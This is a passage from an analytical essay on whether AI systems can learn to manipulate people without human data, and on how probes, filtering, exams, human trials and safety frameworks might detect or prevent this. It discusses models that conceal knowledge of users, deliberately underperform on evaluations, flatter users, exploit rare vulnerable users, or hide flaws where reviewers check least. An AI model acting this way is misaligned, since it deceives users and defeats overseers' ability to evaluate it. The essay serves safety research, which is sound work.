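Chen and colleagues also changed the chatbot's activations, which gave better evidence that it had a model of the user than their probes' accuracy did. For each trait, they asked the chatbot 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and pushed the activations towards one kind of user or another. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to its setting. With the most effective probes, it was right 93 to 100 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. In one case, the chatbot had mentioned both direct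 and connecting flights to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

The wording of these questions stayed the same, so Garg's objection doesn't apply to this result. In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen and colleagues report that such representations affected the answers of every language model they tested. The representations can also be wrong. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that language models infer a user's identity from stereotyped cues, and that for some groups the inference persists even after the user has contradicted it. Shifting the activations towards what the user said reduced these errors.

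### Can the model state what it represents?

A chatbot's representation of a user would be declarative knowledge if the chatbot could describe it whenever someone asked. Some evidence suggests that it often can't, or doesn't. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to read an assistant's beliefs about its user from the assistant's activations. The network worked better than asking the assistant directly. It also predicted how the assistant would behave after the researchers edited its internals, which makes it less likely that the network was only picking up wording.

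*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) describes what looks like a similar gap. When asked to identify users' traits, Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, mostly did no better than always guessing the largest group, while probes on smaller models usually did better than that in some layers. But the researchers questioned one model and probed others, so this doesn't show that any single model held more than it could state. A developer could also create such a gap deliberately. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to reply as if it knew that the user was a woman and to deny knowing this when asked.

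In other cases, models can state at least part of what they assume. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models what they thought a user wanted. On requests for personal advice and similar messages, the most common two-word phrase in the answers was "seeking validation". The researchers then trained probes on the models' stated assumptions and used the probes to change the models' activations, which could make the models more or less sycophantic. The stated assumptions were therefore related to something that affected behaviour, although one of the nine they tested, that the user wanted objectivity, had the opposite of the expected effect.

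Sycophancy may also need very little information about the user. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that the main trigger is the user stating an opinion, and that her claimed level of expertise makes no difference. Even a broad model could please many people by agreeing with every opinion, without representing anything about them except what they had just said.

### Probes of persuasion, and what probes can miss

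Knowing whether someone is giving way would help a system manipulate her. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for this information in a small Llama model while it read conversations. They trained probes on dialogues written by GPT-4o, then tested them on real conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. The probes could often find the point at which someone agreed or refused, but they also made simple mistakes, such as labeling a friendly "Have a nice day!" at the end of a failed attempt as a success.

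The Llama model was only reading these conversations, so the experiment shows that information about persuasion is available inside a language model, but not that a model uses it when it tries to persuade someone. One could test that by probing a chatbot while it argues with a person, then changing its internal representation of that person's resistance. If the chatbot uses this information, its arguments should change.

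Two studies show why that second step is necessary. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe that separates true statements from false ones and found that the internal features most closely aligned with it were not necessarily the ones the model used. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a readout that predicted how firmly a model had settled on an action, with a correlation of 0.77, but altering the same activations did not reliably steer the model towards the intended action.

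Changing activations can also mislead people. A large change may put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that on one set of questions, the same change had opposite effects at the start of a conversation and after a long one. A developer who tested a correction only on short conversations could make things worse in long ones.

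Research on image networks that count objects makes it harder to show that a system has no model of people. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found parts of these networks where a probe could read the count, but changing the activations didn't affect the network's answer. In other parts, the probe could read very little, yet changing the activations did affect the answer. A probe that finds no model of people may therefore have missed something that affects what a system does.

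### What "no human model" would guarantee

A developer could sincerely say that the two-state recommender has no model of people and be wrong, because the one number it stores is such a model. Probing a larger system would help only if the developer knew what to look for. For example, probing the therapy chatbot of Williams and colleagues for users' age and education would not have shown that it encouraged people who liked red.

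A system could also harm people even if its developer is right that it has no model of them, as with the program that always shows inflammatory items. To discover the harm, someone would have to measure what happens to the users, because the program contains no information about them.

Still, a system with no model of humans could not manipulate people in every way. A system that could get a particular engineer to do any of a hundred different things over several weeks, by planning around her likely reactions, would probably need a good deal of information about how she responds, because this is the broad, long-term skill that the theorem of Richens and colleagues describes. Keeping that information out of the system would protect her, but not the millions of people on whom a single fixed trick might work.

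## Can a system kept away from human data still acquire the skill?

Nearly all the systems described so far learned from people. The bandit adversary was trained against a model that imitated 484 players, feeds learn from clicks, and chatbots are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. A human-blind system would have no such data. Whether it could still learn to exploit people depends on how strictly its designers exclude human data from its training, and on what happens once people start to use it.

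### Ways of keeping people out

One proposal, called STEM AI, would train a powerful system only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Engineers would also inspect its internals to check that it was not modeling anything else. Such a system might predict how proteins fold or design tiny machines. It would be much less useful for running a company, and useless for research on how to make other AI systems do what people want.

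Another idea is to raise AI systems in artificial worlds. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that a system trained in a virtual environment generated by a program is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell describes a far more elaborate version, in which agents would live and die in simulated worlds, typically fantasy worlds with magic in place of technology. The agents would lack the concepts needed to suspect they were in a simulation. Panels of human judges would score how well the agents treated one another, but the agents would never receive the scores. Cannell argues that training data limits what any mind can do, and gives the example that John von Neumann, raised in a village in 400 BC, might have become another Pythagoras but would more likely have become a farmer.

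These worlds would hide our civilisation from the agents, but not all information about how people think. The agents would have to cooperate and compete with other minds, which Cannell expects to be much like ours, and an agent that learned to deceive its neighbours might later deceive people. Language models trained on human text would help to build the worlds. The judges' scores would also help decide which designs engineers developed further, so human reactions would shape the agents.

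The strictest standard comes from *Side-channels* (2022), by a researcher who writes as davidad. He proposes giving a system only inputs that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds had built the system and atoms worked differently. His example is a program that learns Go by playing against itself. The system would also run without a clock, a network connection or any source of randomness, so that its results depended only on those inputs.

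Keeping a system away from human data is a strong defence against its learning to exploit specific human weaknesses, because learning that skill needs feedback from people, or at least some data about them. Nothing in a game of Go between two copies of a program depends on whether people are vain, tired or bad at probability, so the program can't have learned from its games that people reward flattery. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the games don't contain that information.

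Critics replied that real computers are never perfectly sealed. For example, stray radiation can flip a bit in memory. Davidad cites error rates of 0.2 to 20 faults per billion device-hours, and estimates that training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took one to three million device-hours. That implies at most about 0.06 faults in the whole run, and a random fault would carry no information about human psychology. Rounding errors might reveal a little about the computer's design, but it would be much harder to work out from that what makes people feel guilty.

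The main loss in performance comes from restricting the system's inputs. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022) builds on davidad's argument and concludes that such confinement needn't reduce performance. Davidad had said this only about running the computation without randomness, where it may well be true. But a system that is supposed to design a faster chip has to know which tools are for sale, what its customers want from a chip and how existing factories work, which would differ from how the octopuses' factories work.

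### What filtering removes

Most developers want systems that can use language, so they are more likely to filter the training text than to do without it. Rathi and Radford removed medical content from the training data of small language models in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Deleting individual words and word fragments worked much better than deleting whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

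In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological weapons out of their models' training data. The models stayed fairly resistant through up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far longer than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. But when given a relevant summary with a question, the filtered models could use it to answer.

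Filtering is also cheap to undo for anyone who has the missing data. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. Filtering hurt the larger models more, but retraining on the missing sequences restored almost all the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time.

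A system may acquire much of a skill from everything else it learns. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games in which nobody was ever in check. They then showed these models a first check and had them rank the legal replies. The top choice matched the human player's move in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models that had trained on checks.

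In a related test, the models were shown chess games that included checks but were not trained to predict the replies. One of them gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, so it had not learned that a player must respond. When the researchers restored the missing training, such models needed less than 1 per cent of the data a new model would have needed (or 3 to 8 per cent, counting a warm-up stage that contained none of the missing material). They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn a scrambled version of the rule, although a new model would have found the two versions equally hard. Their general knowledge of chess therefore helped more with the real rule than with the scrambled one.

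None of these four studies removed information about people. If knowledge of people works like knowledge of checks in chess, a filtered system might need only a little contact with people to catch up. But a reply to a check is an ordinary chess move made under an extra constraint, while physics has much less in common with human reactions such as embarrassment. I expect training only on physics would help a system less when it started learning about people, though nobody seems to have measured this.

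A filter for human behaviour might also leave very little text. A medical filter can delete a sentence about insulin and keep the rest of the page, but a filter for human behaviour would have to remove novels, news, advertisements and forum arguments. Even a chemistry textbook shows what its author thought readers would find confusing. A model can also learn from small remnants. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

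O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Manipulation probably involves both facts and tendencies. A filter might remove the finding that people value a thing more once they own it, but a system can flatter people without any such finding.

### Choosing what looks good

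Outer-loop selection can favour manipulation even if the program contains nothing about the engineers who oversee it. This kind of selection occurs, for example, when engineers reject odd-looking transit plans and repair the program that made them.

Suppose a system produces 100 designs at random. Their true quality and surface appeal are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reviewers see only the sum of the two and pick the design with the highest sum. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected sum is 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55. Quality and appeal contribute equally, so the winner has an expected quality of 1.77 and an expected appeal of 1.77. A reviewer who could see quality directly would pick a design with an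 expected quality of 2.51.

The reviewers still did much better than random picking, which would have given an expected quality of 0. The result gets worse when appeal varies more than quality. If appeal has a standard deviation of *k*, the winner's expected quality is 2.51/√(1 + k²). With *k* = 3, its expected quality is 0.79 and its expected appeal is 7.1. Neither the designs nor the system that produced them contained a model of any person.

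A single lucky design isn't manipulation under the working definition, because nothing makes the system produce another like it. Its next random design will again have an expected appeal of 0. This changes if the reviewers choose between systems. Suppose 100 systems submit one design each, and half of the variance in appeal comes from a lasting habit of the system and half from luck. The winning system's later designs will then have an expected extra appeal of 0.89, half of 1.77. If its habit is to put the costs in an appendix that tired reviewers skip, the system now exploits their tiredness systematically, because doing so worked before. Engineers can strengthen the habit further by making 100 variants of the winner and choosing again, much as wasps strengthened the orchid's scent.

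*Thoughts on Human Models* considers this pressure weaker than direct training on human approval, mainly because it acts less often. A rough calculation supports this. Choosing one design in 100 conveys at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information about the reviewers. A team that made one such choice on each of 250 working days would supply at most about 1,660 bits a year. By comparison, the imitation player in the bandit game learned from 48,400 choices between two squares, which could carry up to 48,400 bits. But a company that tests many versions of a product on millions of customers selects much faster than a team of engineers, which may make selection hard to distinguish from training.

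### Traces of the people who set the task

A task that seems unrelated to psychology can still contain information about people. A transit problem includes rush hours, the height of steps and how far passengers will walk. Abstract puzzles also contain some of this information. *Thoughts on Human Models* says this is especially true if their designers adjusted them to resemble problems that people care about.

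Rohin Shah and others have used such traces deliberately. In one of their simulated rooms, an unbroken vase stands in a robot's way. Someone has been living there and would probably have knocked the vase over by now if they didn't care about it, so the robot infers that it should go around the vase. The robot never sees the person or receives any feedback.

Knowing what people like is different from knowing how to exploit them, and the height of a step reveals little about anyone's vanity. But engineering documents also record many human weaknesses. A guard on a saw suggests that people get careless, a confirmation prompt before a file is deleted suggests that they act too quickly, and a rule that two pilots must read a checklist aloud suggests that one pilot would skip items. A system trained on these documents might learn a lot about human inattention without reading any psychology.

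Such a leak would also be hard to measure. In principle, researchers could train the same system in many worlds where people had different weaknesses and see whether its internals differed, but they have only one world to work with.

### Bluffing without human data

Programs have learned to bluff people without any data about people. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em after learning its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself. In 2022 DeepMind's DeepNash, which also trained against itself, reached the top three on a website for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. It sometimes used a weak piece to chase a strong one, so that its opponent would think the weak piece was the stronger of the two.

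A simplified poker hand shows that bluffing need not exploit any human weakness. The pot holds 10 chips, and the program has a card that is equally likely to win or lose. It can bet 10 chips or give up. If it bets, its opponent can fold, which gives the program the pot, or pay 10 chips to see the card.

If the program bets only when it has the winning card, a sensible opponent always folds, and the program earns 5 chips a hand on average. Suppose it also bets half the time when it has the losing card. One bet in three is now a bluff. An opponent who pays to see the card loses 10 chips two times in three and gains 20 chips one time in three, so she does no better by paying than by folding. The program now earns an average of 7.5 chips a hand whether she pays or folds.

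The right amount of bluffing depends only on the stakes, and it would work equally well against a nonhuman opponent. The program exploits the fact that its card is hidden. A perfect reasoner would lose just as much to the program, so the bluffing isn't manipulation under the working definition. In full-size poker, people also lose because they make mistakes, but a program can profit from those mistakes without targeting them.

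Now suppose the opponent is timid and folds to 80 per cent of bets. The program's best strategy is then to bet every time, which earns it 9 chips a hand instead of 7.5. The extra 1.5 chips do come from a weakness in her judgement. The program can't learn that she is timid by playing against itself, so it has to learn this from her.

### Learning during use

A poker program might quickly learn how often an opponent folds. If it had to distinguish between an opponent who folds to half of its bets and one who folds to 80 per cent of them, about 16 bets would typically give it odds of 20 to one in favour of the right answer. Pluribus didn't adapt to its opponents in this way, but a designer could add the ability.

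A system that knows nothing about people when it is deployed will start to receive their replies, questions, approvals and complaints. Developers could stop these from changing the system itself by freezing its parameters. But many language models can still learn within a conversation, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did when they used the summaries. A frozen system with a memory of past conversations could keep learning about a particular user for years. If developers train the next version on records of those conversations, that version will no longer be human-blind.

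Some tasks allow a stricter separation. In the debate that Bensinger published, Shah pointed out that developers can sometimes replace human graders with an automatic test that looks only at results. A program that checks mathematical proofs, for example, isn't affected by confident wording, so a system trained only on its verdicts would get no reward for pleasing anyone. Such tests are much harder to write for a transit system, and with automatic grading people lose the chance to correct the AI's reasoning as well as its results.

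People would still read the output of a system kept away from human data. *Side-channels* acknowledges that output which reaches human minds could have effects that are hard to avoid or even notice. Limiting what goes into the system makes it less likely to have learned which effects to aim for, but doesn't prevent the effects themselves.

### Working people out by reasoning

A system that is good enough at learning in general might learn to manipulate people without being taught. If it could teach itself to repair a machine invented after its training, it could perhaps teach itself manipulation in the same way. It might also have a reason to, as Shah warned. Developers who rely on its ignorance would have to keep the same facts hidden as the system got better at working things out.

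However, reasoning can't replace evidence about which of many possible weaknesses people have. The bandit adversaries lost most of their advantage against a different kind of player, even in the game they had trained on. A brilliant system that had seen only Go would have no reason to expect people to feel guilt, let alone respond to guilt trips. It would have to experiment on them, and somebody might notice the early failures.

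A system trained on science would be in a much better position, because it could infer from evolutionary biology that its makers probably care about their children, want their group's approval and fear exclusion. It might not be able to work out how best to use these facts on a particular engineer, but they would give it some approaches to try.

Some weaknesses don't depend on biology. Any reviewer, human or not, has limited time to check a long piece of work. A system that wanted to get a flawed design past a reviewer could reason that she was less likely to find a flaw that took a week to check for than one that took a minute, and could put the flaw in the part that was slowest to check.

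## Can questions about psychology show that a system is safe?

A developer who has tried to keep people out of a system's training will want to know whether it worked. The cheapest check is a verbal test. The developer could ask the system what embarrasses people, why they buy things they don't need and what they tend to do when they are tired. If it has no idea, it seems to pose little danger of manipulating anybody. The argument has two steps:

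1. The system fails the questions, so it lacks knowledge of people.
2. It lacks knowledge of people, so it cannot manipulate them.

The first step fails if a system has information that it can't or won't put into words. The video feed can't produce words, and some of what a chatbot learned from feedback may affect only its behaviour, as may have happened with the users who liked red. Researchers have trained a model to act on a fact about its user while denying that it knew the fact. Some models also use what they know only when prompted to.

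Even when a system's failure to answer questions about psychology correctly shows that it has no knowledge of people, the system may still be unsafe. For example, a program that always shows inflammatory items provokes people even though it contains no knowledge of them.

Psychologists who study apes and very young children can't rely on an exam either, so they watch what their subjects do. Moore and colleagues describe a test in which an experimenter struggles with one of two boxes and a child can help by unlocking one. Other researchers have adapted it for great apes. Watching behavior is also the obvious way to assess a feed.

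Stating psychology and steering people can come apart in both directions:

| | Can steer people | Cannot steer people |
|---|---|---|
| **Can state psychology** | o3, which persuaded human targets | A program that looks up answers in a psychology textbook |
| **Cannot state psychology** | The adversary in the bandit game | A program that has learned only Go, by playing itself |

An exam tells the top row from the bottom row. Anyone worried about manipulation needs to tell the left column from the right.

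### Models that know what Mary knows

Language models sometimes behave a little like the textbook program. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one of them, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models had to answer whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

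| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

The models nearly always answered that Mary didn't know about the mould, but then often predicted that she would report it. In more than a third of the stories, GPT-5, the newest of them, was wrong about what people would do.

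The first and last columns probably exaggerate the gap. The main character is unaware of the problem in every story, so a model could get full marks on the first question by always answering no. The tiny Llama-3.2-1B scored 92 per cent on it, while a version three times the size scored 62. Likewise, the right answer to the last question is always that the action was reasonable, so a model that answers "unreasonable" whenever a story mentions mould or a venomous snake will score far below chance. The middle question is a better guide because it offers two specific actions.

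Much of the gap in the middle column closed when Gu and colleagues reminded models of their own answers about what the person knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for predicting behaviour rose from 67 to 97 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 50 to 83. Telling models to think step by step helped much less. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger without considering that the neighbour didn't know the snake was there. More recently, Gemini 3.1 Pro also needed prompting to consider what its partner knew in Rocca and colleagues' word-picking game.

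A developer who used only the middle question would conclude that GPT-4o predicts people's behavior no better than chance. Yet GPT-4o changed people's political views in the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. A model's failure to apply psychology in one kind of story therefore doesn't show that it cannot steer people.

### When failing does count

Failure can still be good evidence. How good depends on how often a system with the skill would fail, compared with one without it.

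Suppose that a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a language model is skilled at manipulation. Suppose also that a skilled model would fail the exam 5 per cent of the time, and an unskilled one 50 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model which fails is skilled is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.275,

or about 9 per cent. The exam has told the developer a lot.

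Now suppose the system is a feed. It would fail the exam whether or not it was skilled, so both failure rates are 100 per cent and the probability stays at 50 per cent. Harder exams, or more of them, wouldn't change that.

The table adds two more cases, again with invented failure rates.

| System | Skilled systems that fail | Unskilled systems that fail | Chance of skill after failing |
|---|---|---|---|
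| Ordinary language model | 5% | 50% | 9% |
| Model trained without psychology, then on users' approval | 90% | 95% | 49% |
| Feed with no language | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Model that may be hiding what it knows | 80% | 50% | 62% |

A psychology exam gives evidence of how well an ordinary language model can persuade, because the model learned to persuade from human writing that also contains plenty of psychology. A model that didn't pick up the psychology probably missed much of the persuasion too.

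Filtering psychology out of a model's training text makes a psychology exam a worse test of whether the model can manipulate people. If a developer filters the text and then trains the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model will probably fail the exam, but it could still have learned from the ratings whom to flatter. This is a problem for human-blind systems, because the more thoroughly developers remove stated psychology, the less they can infer from a failed exam about skill the model gained elsewhere.

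In the last row, a model that fails the test is more likely to be skilled than one that passes. That could happen if skilled models were better at recognising a test and had some reason to do badly on it. Developers already take this possibility seriously for other dangers. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

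### Trying the system on people

The most direct alternative is to let a system try to influence people and compare them with people who had no contact with it. This works for systems with or without language, as the bandit adversary showed.

Google DeepMind has run some of the largest trials designed to test for manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each person considered either a public policy or a choice between two investment funds or two food supplements. They rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to the chatbot for at least five turns or read a set of cards arguing for one side. Afterwards they rated their opinion again and had chances to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

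The chatbot always had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to prefer the riskier fund. One version also had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The other had instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up. The next table shows how many of the people who had leaned the other way switched to the side the chatbot or the cards favoured.

| Topic | Chatbot told to manipulate | Chatbot given only the goal | Cards |
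|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On investment and policy, both versions of the chatbot did significantly better than the cards and did not differ significantly from each other. On health, only the version told to manipulate beat the cards, perhaps partly because those cards were unusually persuasive. They looked like reviews from people who had tried the supplements.

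People's actions changed less than their opinions. About 15 per cent of people who discussed a policy with either version gave some of their bonus to a related cause, compared with 12 per cent of those who read cards, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect was clearer for investment, where about 60 per cent of people who talked to a chatbot staked an extra bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52 per cent of the others.

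The researchers also had a language model count manipulative tactics in the policy conversations. It found them in 30 per cent of replies from the chatbot told to manipulate and 9 per cent of replies from the other, but the two chatbots changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, either because they backfire or because the chatbot may have used them when it was already failing to persuade. These results suggest that an inspector can't estimate a chatbot's influence by counting its manipulative tactics. The counts were also unreliable, because on difficult cases the language model agreed with human labellers only 57 per cent of the time.

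A bigger limitation is that the trials measured persuasion, which is not always manipulation. Someone might choose a different fund because the chatbot explained the risks better than a card could. To find out whether the chatbot influenced people through a weakness in their judgement, researchers would need more comparisons, such as a chatbot that tries to help people decide or a trial in which people can check facts. Participants in the policy studies could not leave the browser window because the researchers had invented the charities and didn't want anyone looking them up.

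Results from one country may not hold in another. People in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The studies did not cover companionship or romance, where chatbots might have more influence, or test highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people.

### Rare victims

Because trials report averages, they can miss a system that exploits only a few people. The therapy chatbot learned to do this when only 2 per cent of its users were exploitable, and public benchmarks did not detect it.

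Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which 421 people talked to chatbots and 189 read cards. Suppose all 421 had talked to a chatbot that could exploit only 2 per cent of people, or about eight of them. If it raised their probability of making some bad choice from 30 to 80 per cent, the average for the whole group would rise by one percentage point. In a trial of this size, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by about four points. The researchers would need about 33,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-point effect.

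Testers could instead recruit people who are likely to be vulnerable, such as recovering gamblers, but it would be unethical to let a chatbot try to make them gamble. Testers would also have to guess correctly who is vulnerable. If people who like red were especially vulnerable, nobody would think to recruit them.

A trial can also make a system more dangerous. It records what the system tried and how people reacted, and a system can learn to manipulate people from that record. Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations from earlier trials to make chatbots more persuasive. Google DeepMind aims to publish its data so that other researchers can test their own models. This is useful for safety research, but the data could also help someone make a chatbot more manipulative.

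To avoid teaching a human-blind system about people, testers would have to freeze its parameters, clear its memory after each person and keep the records out of later training. Even then, a developer who tests twenty versions and releases the one with the best result is selecting for whatever passes the trial, which could be harmlessness or a tendency to exploit only people the trial didn't include.

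### What laboratories and regulators ask for

AI companies disagree about whether manipulation belongs among the most serious risks. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's rules for dangerous capabilities, in September of that year. A model reaches the critical level if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, likely causing severe harm.

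According to Google's report of November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach this level. It influenced people more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did use manipulative tactics more often. The results were not near Google's "alert threshold", which is meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. But the account of the test doesn't give a figure for that threshold, so outsiders can't judge how far the results were from it.

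Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, still calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. It covers only misuse that could cause large-scale harm, so it would probably not cover a companion app that learned from its users to make lonely people feel guilty about leaving.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, where it had been one of four categories of risk since 2023. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures can stop a customer from running a propaganda campaign, but they are less suited to a model that picks up manipulative habits from training. Later that month, OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o. A test of political persuasion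 might well have missed the sycophancy too.

In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven critical areas of risk.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories with the most advanced models to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The methods it suggests include sets of questions and answers, adversarial testing, simulations and studies with people. A company could reasonably use questions to look for knowledge that would help a manipulator, but treating a model's wrong answers as proof of safety would be much harder to justify.

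*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* points out that both the code and the AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. That definition works even for systems that can't explain what they do, because an outcome can be harmful whatever the system understands. But the Act's ban requires significant harm, and researchers can't ethically cause that much harm in an experiment. They have to infer the danger from experiments with small stakes, such as a bonus of a pound or two.

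### Checks that put nobody at risk

Simulated users cost little to run, and nobody gets hurt if a chatbot tells them to take drugs. Researchers can also create any number of simulated users of a rare type, as Williams and colleagues did.

Simulated people don't behave quite like real ones. When language models played the participants in Google DeepMind's policy study, the chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative tactics in 65 per cent of its replies, more than twice as often as with real people. The chatbot given only a goal used them in 22 per cent of its replies, compared with 9 per cent with real people. Simulations can also make a system look safer than it is. A test with simulated viewers who never get tired can't show that a feed exploits tiredness, and a language model that plays a lonely person will react as lonely people do in the text it learned from, which may leave out reactions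 that real lonely people don't write down.

Some tests measure only whether a model tries to persuade people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, almost always tried when asked to argue for controversial claims or conspiracy theories. A model that refuses is safer than one that agrees, but this kind of test doesn't measure how many people the models would have convinced. It also doesn't apply to a recommendation feed, because nobody asks a feed to argue for anything.

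An auditor could ignore the system's answers altogether and investigate what it had a chance to learn. For a feed, she would want to know

- which human reactions reach it, and whether it goes on learning from them after release,
- what earns it reward, and how much weight it gives to later clicks,
- which versions the company tried and discarded, and why, and
- whether records of its use go into training the next version.

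These questions can expose a danger that no exam would find, such as a discount factor high enough to make provoking users worthwhile. Evidence that no human data or feedback had reached a system by any route would be a strong reason to think that it hadn't learned particular human weaknesses.

But she would rarely find that. Most useful systems have had some contact with human data, and a list of what a system could have learned doesn't show what it did learn. Small remnants in the data may matter, and a company may keep no record of when its staff informally favoured one version over another.

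Probes of a system's internals could fill part of this gap by showing what it represents about its users. But they work best when researchers already have a specific suspicion, and they would find nothing in a system that manipulates people with one fixed trick.

### Removing the reason to manipulate

Developers could try to remove a system's incentive to manipulate people, rather than try to show that it can't. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to do this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They start from what they call *delicate* parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to specify the right reward for. Few people would want a company to decide which beliefs its feed should encourage, but they might agree that the feed shouldn't be rewarded for changing them.

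Let Z be the delicate part of the world. An ordinary learner chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value of

U(a, Z_a),

where U is its total reward and Z_a is what Z would become if it took that action. Farquhar and colleagues train it to maximise

U(a, Z_ā)

instead, where Z_ā is what Z would have become if the system had taken some default action *ā*. The system still gets credit for the other effects of its action, but none for the effects that work by changing Z. This is a *path-specific objective*, because it counts only some of the causal paths from action to reward.

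In their example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. With an ordinary objective, the robot learns to push the person into the river and take the short way. With the new objective, it evaluates its plans as if the person would stay in the way whatever it did. Pushing then gains it nothing, so it goes the long way. But if the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

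The two-state recommender shows what this might do for a feed. If the user's state, neutral or provoked, is treated as delicate, the program calculates as if she will stay in her current state. With a discount factor of 0.9, showing a neutral user moderate items is now worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, and showing her inflammatory ones is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The program no longer gains by provoking her at any discount factor.

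But if something else provokes her, inflammatory items are worth 8 and moderate ones 2, so the program will show her inflammatory items for as long as she stays provoked. It might also provoke her by accident while trying items at random, as the myopic program did. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm.

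They tested the idea on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as something the recommender could fairly try to win. Users' interests drifted less than with ordinary training, and the recommender remained about as accurate. Interests still drifted because these simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

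The method also requires designers to decide in advance which parts of a person are delicate, and to estimate how those parts would have developed without the system's influence. They generally can't learn this from experiments beyond a single step, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions. For a feed, that means someone has to model people, which a human-blind project was meant to avoid.

The method also doesn't address weaknesses that people already have. A feed can keep a viewer up until one in the morning by responding to tiredness it didn't cause. The new objective allows this, just as it allows the robot to respond to a person who has already fallen into the river.

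### What an inspector could honestly certify

An inspector who has only asked questions can certify that a specific version of a system gave wrong answers to those questions, given the way she asked them. She can add that this makes the system less likely to be a skilled manipulator if it is an ordinary language model with no sign of filtering or concealment, but not if it is a recommendation feed.

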